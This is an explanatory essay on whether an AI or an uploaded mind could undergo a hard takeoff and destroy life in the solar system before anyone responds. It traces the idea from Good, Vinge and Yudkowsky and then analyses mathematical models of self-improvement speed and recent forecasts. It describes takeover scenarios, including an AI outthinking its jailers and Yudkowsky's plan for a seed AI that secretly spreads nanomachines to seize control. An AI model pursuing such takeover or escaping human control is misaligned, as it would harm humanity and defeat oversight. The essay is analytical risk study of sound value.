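# Hard takeoff: could an AI or an uploaded mind destroy the solar system before anyone could respond?

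## What the scenario says and where it came from

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence that ends before anyone outside the process can respond. In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades. In the most extreme version of a hard takeoff, an artificial intelligence (AI) makes this rise, has goals that leave no room for people, builds its own means of acting on the physical world, and destroys all other intelligent life in the solar system. A single upload, which is a human mind running on a computer that reproduces the workings of the original brain, could do the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this case a transcending upload. In both cases, the destruction happens before the rest of humanity has had the chance to upload.

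In this scenario, the rise usually comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this makes AI progress accelerate dramatically, the result is an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement and a hard takeoff are separate ideas, and either can happen without the other. Writers at AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, point out that ordinary work by human researchers might produce a large enough leap for a hard takeoff. Self-improvement could also be gradual at first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

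The older literature calls a dangerous AI "unfriendly", while people now usually say "misaligned". Both words cover any powerful AI whose goals are incompatible with human survival or interests. An AI could fit this description without hating people, for example if it wanted to use their atoms for something else.

### Good's argument and Vinge's clock

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. If people could build the first one, a better designer should be able to improve on it, and each new machine could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last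 invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, provided the first machine isn't already at some ceiling. But it contains no clock. If each round of improvement took twenty years, Good's conclusion would still hold and nobody would call the result a hard takeoff. (Good's own timing was off. He thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century.)

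In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) emphasised how fast the change could be. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a greater intelligence would run those experiments faster still and would work on the next intelligence, among other things. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". He admitted that he had only analogies for what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

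Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and he did not think anyone could keep such a mind locked up. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than its jailers, one of their days would give it some 2,700 years to look for a way out. The factor of a million is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that outsiders could be hopelessly slow even if the machine never improved itself. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", since the mind is merely fast. A strong version would also think better in kind, a difference he doubted speed could make up for. He did not expect a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however quickly it ran, to add up to a human insight.

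He also did not expect governments to prevent it. Every advance in automation brings economic and military advantages, so he thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first.

### A plan in which AI was the rescue

The next stage took place on mailing lists, including the Extropians list, a meeting place for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. One of its most active members was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than anyone to make hard takeoff a serious topic. In September 1998, he told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that a sentence of Vinge's had settled how he would spend his life. He was sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He was prepared to accept that,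 writing that humanity would die some day anyway and might die giving birth to something greater.

The idea that a superintelligence might use up the human race was circulating by 1998. Yudkowsky treated this as a loss he might have to accept, not yet as a disaster to prevent.

*SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), posted to the same list on 1 January 2000, announced a much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The copy that survives on a mirror site is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, so some of its wording may be later than the announcement. It defines failure as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System", which is very nearly the outcome in the extreme scenario. But the danger Yudkowsky had in mind was nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves.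 He expected its invention to lead quickly to nuclear war or to war with nanoweapons, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. He argued that to avoid this, people had to build a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself, before the nanoweapons arrived.

The plan also explains why the scenario concerns the whole solar system and not just Earth. Yudkowsky wanted survival stations in space in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. They would be out of the line of fire and able to sustain and enlarge a small population. He reasoned that if any intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually write an AI, so the loss would be permanent only if every outpost was destroyed.

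He set his deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive at the then-current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, uploading at 2040 and uploading for everyone at 2060. He thought money and effort could speed up AI enough for it to arrive before the threat from nanotechnology, and he aimed for 2010 or preferably 2005. Uploading was so far behind that he considered it basically impossible to develop in time.

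The rescue was a hard takeoff followed by a takeover. Yudkowsky expected a self-modifying AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, because each gain in programming skill would help it improve itself further. To support the idea of a jump around the human level, he argued, without measurements, that modern humans program better than Neanderthals. The AI would then use a small laboratory, which he proposed to keep in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. There it would develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, with a range from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. Tiny machines would quietly reproduce and spread across the world until, probably a few hours later, there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. He warned that he was no expert on nanotechnology and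 that "I could be totally off base".

The rescue in this story depended on the AI having the right goals. If its goals were different, almost every step of the extinction scenario would already be in place: the AI's sudden rise, the secrecy, the self-replicating machines, and people learning of them too late to object.

### How the rescuer became the threat

Yudkowsky reversed his view in stages between 2000 and late 2002, and described them in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. At first, he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right, better than people could, and do it. In 2000 he thought of a small objection. Even if life had no meaning and pure logic gave a superintelligence no motives, some people might still prefer that it not kill them, and they would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that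 respected their wish. He considered this a minor flaw, but fixing it meant asking, for the first time in technical terms, how anyone would write a morality into a machine.

Yudkowsky gave his first full answer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published in June 2001, a year after he co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He wrote that most forms of unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, one that could end intelligent life originating on Earth. He had dropped the old assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous. But he still considered AI intrinsically safer than nanotechnology and still argued against delay. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he later recalled that he had treated friendliness as a contingency plan and otherwise still wanted to charge ahead with his best idea of the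 moment.

The 2001 document also has a passage close to the extreme scenario. Yudkowsky was discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as uploads in many independent computer societies. He imagined each society growing from its own seed AI. He argued that most of these AIs would be good, but that if people kept making them, an "evil aggressor AI" would eventually turn up, as the ace of spades does if one flips through enough cards. It would consume everyone in the solar system who was not protected by an existing superintelligence. This argument depends on people making many AIs. The scenario in which the first AI wins outright needs a separate argument that the first one would be bad.

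Yudkowsky reversed his position completely in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that a new understanding of optimization made him reexamine his 1997 AI designs and see what they would really have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. Until then he had never quite believed that the future could be lost. Now he accepted that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for taking the risk. He decided to stop and to say that he did not yet know how to build such a machine safely. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

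In these essays, written six years later, he recalls his own mistakes in order to draw a moral from them. But documents from the time confirm the main steps. In the 1998 post he accepts human extinction, in the 2000 plan he relies on AI as the rescue, and in the 2001 treatise he recognizes the danger but is still in a hurry. By 2008 he was writing that an unfriendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed, on its own timescale, without bothering with robot armies or blackmail. His account of what was physically possible had hardly changed since the 2000 plan, and no experiment had been done in between, but he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want.

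### Why it mattered who had uploaded by then

In the scenario, the world ends "before anyone else can be uploaded", and for this circle uploading was close to the point of the whole enterprise. In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky recalled his earlier dream of being uploaded and walking through his favourite fictional worlds, with a faster mind, no pain and effective immortality. Much of this follows from the idea of uploading itself. A mind that exists as data can have backups, so the loss of one body or building need not be fatal. It can also run on faster hardware, which would let it think at the speed of the machines rather than that of Vinge's jailers.

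In 2001 Yudkowsky described what he thought would follow a hard takeoff by a friendly AI. The AI would develop nanotechnology as fast as physics allows, become a kind of operating system for the solar system that prevents people from harming each other, and sweep the Earth with its machines. It would then offer every living person a choice between staying on the old Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system. Money would play no part in it. Uploading comes last in this sequence, as a gift from the AI. An unfriendly AI would begin the same way but never make the offer.

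In *Re: AI Researchers: Are They Evil?* (1999), a contributor to the Extropians list who signed himself Robert argued that whether people could upload on their own, before a superintelligence existed, depended on the order of two inventions. If chemists got self-assembling molecular computers to work before anyone had a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, there would be enough hardware for uploading but no easy way to turn the solar system into a superintelligence. If the assembler came first, the superintelligence would arrive before the uploads. Yudkowsky granted that some people would prefer the uploads to win, but he advised them not to sabotage AI projects to bring that about, since infighting would only make nanotechnological war more likely.

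Being an upload would give little protection by itself. In Yudkowsky's card-deck passage, the survivors are those a superintelligence defends, and an undefended upload is as vulnerable as anyone else. Backups help only if they are somewhere the attacker has not reached.

### How fast is "hard"?

Definitions of a hard takeoff set time limits ranging from minutes to a few years. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave two limits in the same document, "weeks or hours" in a table of design assumptions and days or hours in the glossary. Bostrom's range for a fast takeoff is minutes to days. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj and Ben Goertzel put the limit at months or less. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy extended it to a few years because even that might be too short for society to react properly. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's later writing, says a hard takeoff takes minutes, days or months.

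A takeoff of the same length can therefore count as slow or hard, depending on the definition. Yudkowsky's table lists "months or years" under slow takeoff, while Bugaj and Goertzel would call a takeoff of some months hard. The definitions also differ on when a takeoff ends, so two people who both say "three months" may be talking about different events. In Yudkowsky's glossary, a takeoff ends at superintelligence, or at a mind well beyond the human level. On the LessWrong wiki, it ends only when the AI is also capable enough to control the fate of civilization, which includes at least some of the struggle for power that follows the gain in intelligence.

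An exchange on another mailing list, SL4, where Yudkowsky's institute had many supporters, clearly showed why the difference between a hard and a soft takeoff matters. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied to a message in which Goertzel had called this difference the key point in their dispute about safety. Goertzel wrote that a soft takeoff leaves room for government regulation, careful peer review and other safeguards that a hard one does not. He guessed that there would be a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

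Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the runaway. Humans need decades of experience before their intelligence matures, and higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones, so a superintelligent machine might have a lot to learn even if it learned quickly. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a project secret for long in an open society full of whistle-blowers. He thought the public would become alarmed and politicians would act if they had time, but conceded that regulation would otherwise come too late to matter.

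For Yudkowsky, the short limit was partly a safety margin. Engineers design bridges for more and heavier trucks than will probably come, and he likewise wanted AI designers to assume a takeoff of hours, an AI with its own nanotechnology, and no second try after a fatal error. Those assumptions are sensible for design, but they aren't evidence that the takeoff will take hours. He said separately that he considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely course, and that claim needs its own support.

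Allowing a hard takeoff more time makes it more plausible, but also makes it harder to call unstoppable. If the whole rise takes an afternoon, it has to happen on existing computers, because there is no time to build chip factories. Two years is enough time to train several new models and install new hardware, but also for inspectors and courts to act and for somebody to cut the power. However, Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion lasting a year or two, and thought that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding that quickly. He added that regulating or reacting requires knowing what one is aiming for, which also takes time.

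It therefore seems best to judge whether a takeoff is "hard" by comparing its length with the time needed to respond. A six-month takeoff is hard if a working countermeasure takes a year, and soft if the countermeasure takes a week. Awkwardly, this means the same machine, improving at the same speed, could produce a hard takeoff in an unprepared world and a soft one in a prepared world, but the danger would depend on preparation in the same way.

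### The four durations

Measured in this way, the scenario is a claim about four lengths of time:

- **Self-improvement (T₁):** from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence.
- **Power on Earth (T₂):** from that intelligence to enough physical power to defeat all opposition on the planet.
- **The rest of the solar system (T₃):** from control of the Earth to the destruction of all other intelligent life elsewhere.
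- **Human response (T₄):** from the first detectable sign of danger to a countermeasure that works.

If the first sign appears as soon as self-improvement begins, the scenario requires

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ < T₄.

Secrecy helps the attacker because if the process stays hidden for a time h, the right-hand side becomes h + T₄, which is why Hibbard's whistle-blowers matter. The attacker also gains if the stages overlap, for instance if it starts building factories while still improving itself, because the total time is then less than the sum of the stages' times.

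Yudkowsky's early guess for T₁ was hours to weeks. For T₂ he guessed a couple of hours to a couple of weeks of laboratory work, plus a few hours for the machines to multiply. That would give people somewhere between a day and a month or two to save the Earth. Human extinction would not require the third stage as long as nobody can live permanently away from Earth. Destroying the whole solar system would require it, so the attacker's three durations would have to add up to less than the fourth.

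## Calculating how fast an AI could improve itself

The first of the four durations, T₁, is the time AI takes to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. People have been trying to calculate it for about forty years, always starting from the idea that better AI does better research on AI, so the time to the next improvement depends on the improvements already made. The calculations differ in their assumptions about how hard the next improvement is and how long a round of work must take. Depending on those assumptions, T₁ can be a few months, or improvement can peter out before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

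### The series that adds up to four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a very simple version in 1985. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it as a toy model. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and at some point AIs take over all the research that keeps this going. The first doubling still takes two years. But the AI researchers now run on machines twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

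2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Yudkowsky used the same halving series in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. After n doublings the elapsed time is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The machines take three years to become four times as fast as at the start, and they become a thousand times as fast only about a day and a half before the four years end.

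The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but Ord points out that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and capital to sustain the doublings. It also assumes that everything else involved speeds up along with the thinking. The twentieth doubling in the series takes two minutes, during which the AIs would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them.

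The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 times the length of the first round. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and that sum grows without limit. Progress would keep getting faster, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

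### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dropped the fixed doublings and used a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two steps. First, a human-level AI would attract attention and money. Then the project would reach what he called the crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. From there, each gain would help produce the next.

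Ordinary technology is usually a long way from crossover. The guide imagines that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the internet, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. This feedback loop speeds up their work on the next improvement by a factor of 1.0005, which is too little to notice.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for AI. Researchers might have everything ready except one key insight. A human-level machine might read the whole internet and quickly become much better, or its owners might buy more hardware. He concluded that the transition would probably take between minutes and years, though he could not exclude a slow takeoff lasting decades.

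If the AI does all the work and its output is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and falling recalcitrance gives faster growth still. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, progress slows. The equation is true by definition, and its result depends entirely on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. Bostrom had no measurements of either, nor a unit for intelligence. One reader commented below the guide that the chapter gave no sense of how much optimization power would grow or where crossover lay, so its arguments hardly distinguished AI from any other technology.

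A reader asked in another comment why an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This objection has held up well, because developers trained language models on internet text long before the models could do a researcher's work. A human-level AI would therefore have little left to gain from reading the internet.

### The growth equation

Economists had a similar model whose parts they could at least try to measure. It goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995 on how the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from

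dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where

- **A** is software quality, a single number for how good AI software is. In practice it usually means efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train or run a system of a given ability.
- **t** is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
- **E** is effective research labour, which counts human and AI researchers and allows for their speed and skill.
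- **λ** (lambda) is the return to adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

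dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

To see whether progress speeds up, divide both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = cA^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

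The ratio r is the number of times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research labour, if labour grows at a steady percentage rate. After full automation, each doubling of software quality in turn doubles the labour. With r = 1.2, one doubling of software quality leads to 1.2 more, which lead to another 1.44, so each round produces more doublings than the last, whereas with r = 0.8 each round produces fewer.

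Ord uses the same letter, r, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point, but they can be quite different elsewhere.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in their worked example, which makes r about 1.39. They got these values by averaging the central estimates that the researchers Ho and Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI.

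1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double training efficiency.
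5. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Software quality (start = 1) | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

By the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

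At today's pace, nine doublings would take about 40 months, so the whole run fits only a little over three years of software progress into a year and a half. The equation is also no reason to think that software 512 times as efficient would be vastly superhuman. T₁ might end earlier or later than month 17.

The values of r are very uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals (the ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability, if the model is right) run from about 0.73 to 2.09 for one subfield, from 0.38 to 2.71 for another, and from 1.07 to 3.21 for the third. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1. Suppose β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. At r = 0.73, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before, and the first nine take eight years. At r = 3.21, the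 pace reaches ten times today's after about five months.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate may be high partly because, as Chan and colleagues mention, the data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. Even if r is 1.39, the timeline depends on the split between λ and β. Setting λ to 1 and lowering β to 0.72 keeps r the same but lengthens the timeline from 17 months to about 23.

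Other omissions make the calculated speed too low. The estimates mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, including better tools for the model. A few brilliant researchers may also achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case gains in ability would speed up progress more than the equation predicts.

The example's biggest omission may be that it starts at today's pace of research, ignoring any immediate speedup from full automation. Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) per day, and a day of research work takes very roughly 500,000 tokens. That gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. If these additional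 researchers made research five times as fast from the first day, every time in the table would be divided by five, and the 17 months would become about three and a half.

### Ord's correction: improvement comes in rounds

If the equation still holds after month 17, all the remaining doublings take less than two months in total, and A becomes infinite at about month 19. Any value of λ − β above zero makes software quality infinite by some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field believes it would. In August 2026 he added a more specific objection, which also applies long before software quality becomes infinite.

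A differential equation like the one above treats improvement as smooth, so that each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real self-improvement goes in rounds, in which an AI system designs a successor that must be trained before it can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares it to the delay in audio feedback when a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again.

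If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is always finite, however steeply it rises. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Then A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

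(Here T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the lengths of successive rounds, not the durations of the scenario's stages.)

Both conditions are necessary, and greatly exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n units of time and each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is extremely fast improvement. The total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is then finite and A still grows without limit, so there is a singularity.

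Solomonoff's series meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how the series changes if each round must take at least a month, or at least a year.

| Years elapsed | No minimum | One-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| 3.75 | 16× | 16× | 4× |
| 4 | infinite | 64× | 8× |
| 5 | – | 262,144× | 16× |
| 6 | – | about 1 billion× | 32× |

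If each doubling takes at least a month, the first five doublings go as before and take 46.5 months. After that, speed doubles once a month. It no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows about 4,000-fold every year, which would worry people outside the project. If each doubling takes at least a year, the process resembles a somewhat faster Moore's law.

A hard takeoff requires only a large finite rise, so it depends much more on how short a round can be than on whether the curve reaches infinity. T₁ is at least the number of rounds needed times the length of the shortest one. If the rise takes ten rounds and none can be shorter than a month, it takes at least ten months. Yudkowsky's takeoff in hours would need rounds of minutes, or a very few rounds that each brought an enormous gain. Ord's theorem doesn't rule out the second, because it puts no limit on how much a single round can achieve.

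People often confuse generation time with doubling time, the time in which A doubles. The two are the same in Solomonoff's series because each of his rounds exactly doubles the speed, but in general

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(improvement factor per round).

A one-second round that doubles A and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. If every round takes a month but the gains per round keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a month.

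In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about half a month. If a round took three months, about as long as a large training run can last today, each round at that stage would have to make the software 64 times better. That might be possible, but it is a very different claim from "software doubles every two weeks". The length of a round also matters for safety, because people could still have three months to test each system before the next one, though each successor would be a far bigger improvement. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

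He doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the code that feeds it its tasks, which can take seconds. But those cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the model itself changes. Designing better training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore thinks an explosion might go through these phases:

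- **Phase 0.** Human researchers drive exponential growth.
- **Phase 1.** AI does more and more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
- **Phase 2.** Research is fully automated and rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- **Phase 3.** Software approaches a limit and progress levels off.

This picture assumes that each round improves A by a constant factor, which nobody has established. Under that assumption, the standard growth equation might fit phase 1 well and then fail, because it has no minimum generation time. Ord also warns that nobody could tell from a few months of data which kind of growth was under way. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in that pattern, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. The first three months would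 still look like the start of growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

He doesn't mean any of this to be reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### What software quality leaves out

The quantity A usually measures efficiency, but people often mistake a gain in A for an equal gain in intelligence. The step E = kA is simplest if we imagine more copies of the same AI. Ord says that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming smarter. But the extreme scenario depends on one mind far beyond any human, which could differ a lot from a million copies of a competent researcher.

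Chan and colleagues consider both meanings of A. If A measures efficiency in running AI systems, doubling it doubles the number of researchers. If A measures efficiency in training them, doubling it produces a more capable system from the same hardware, and the calculation then needs an estimate of how many ordinary researchers that system is worth. They assume this number rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of r use training efficiency, where the assumption is weakest.

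Intelligence doesn't have an obvious scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate when measured in Elo, the standard rating system for chess players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are correct, so whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the scale one chooses.

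Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. If a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Similarly, Ord doubts that even unlimited computing efficiency would make today's kinds of system good at everything. They learn best where a computer can check the answers automatically, and many kinds of work can't be checked this way.

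The other common mistake is to extend a curve beyond the conditions it was fitted to. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested such models against growth rates of a few percent a year. The 17-month example starts with software doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold growth a year, and speeds up from there. It also assumes that r stays the same while software becomes 512 times better. But r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on a fixed amount of hardware, and nobody knows how far off that point is. An explosion could also stop at the limits of current chips, algorithms or available training data, well short of perfect intelligence.

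### Forecasts that put the pieces together

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought tried to allow for much of this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their estimate depends mainly on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, how large r is, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power together have recently produced in a year, although in the explosion all the progress would come from software. The three-year outcome is a little faster than the 17-month example.

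Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used a different method for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which one company automates its own research and gets superintelligence within a year. In the supporting *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), they split the path to superintelligence into steps and estimated how long each would take human researchers with fixed hardware and no help from AI. They then estimated how much the AI available at each stage would speed up the work.

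| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250× |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | – | 2,000× |

For example, the second step would take 19 years of research at human speed, nine months at 25 times that speed, and less than one month at 250 times. The AIs improve during the step, so the simulation gradually raises the speed-up from 25 to 250, and the median dates for the start and end of the step are four months apart. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

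Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the inputs are largely guesses. Their 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Even at the fast end of the second interval, the rise from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes three months, while Yudkowsky had hours or days in mind.

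They have since revised the forecast several times. In the original version, r was above 1 and each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which concentrates on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling driven by taste alone takes about 20% longer than the last, so the loop does not accelerate by itself. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the original forecast. In the new model, the company's computing power also grows, so superintelligence can arrive even if the loop is too weak to accelerate. After adjusting for things the model omits, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from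 fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance in under three. In *50* (2026), an August episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he gave a median of two years for the same stretch and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more.

Later in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported a change in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that closely matches Ord's point. Until recently, their model had ignored the time it takes to retrain an AI with newly discovered methods. Including it made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Halstead also adjusted his own forecast for the stretch from automated coding to AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for other unavoidable delays nobody had thought of. He also capped the length of many of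 the slow takeoffs, because he expected AI to speed up hardware production too, making a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely.

The expected starting date has moved too. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. In November, after new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress.

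In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, an earlier start tends to go with a shorter T₁, though it does not by itself shorten T₁. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share whose doublings shorten more sharply than in the 2025 forecast rises from about 17% to 35%. This is partly because a setting that makes AI more useful to researchers before full automation also makes it more useful afterwards. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was real. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

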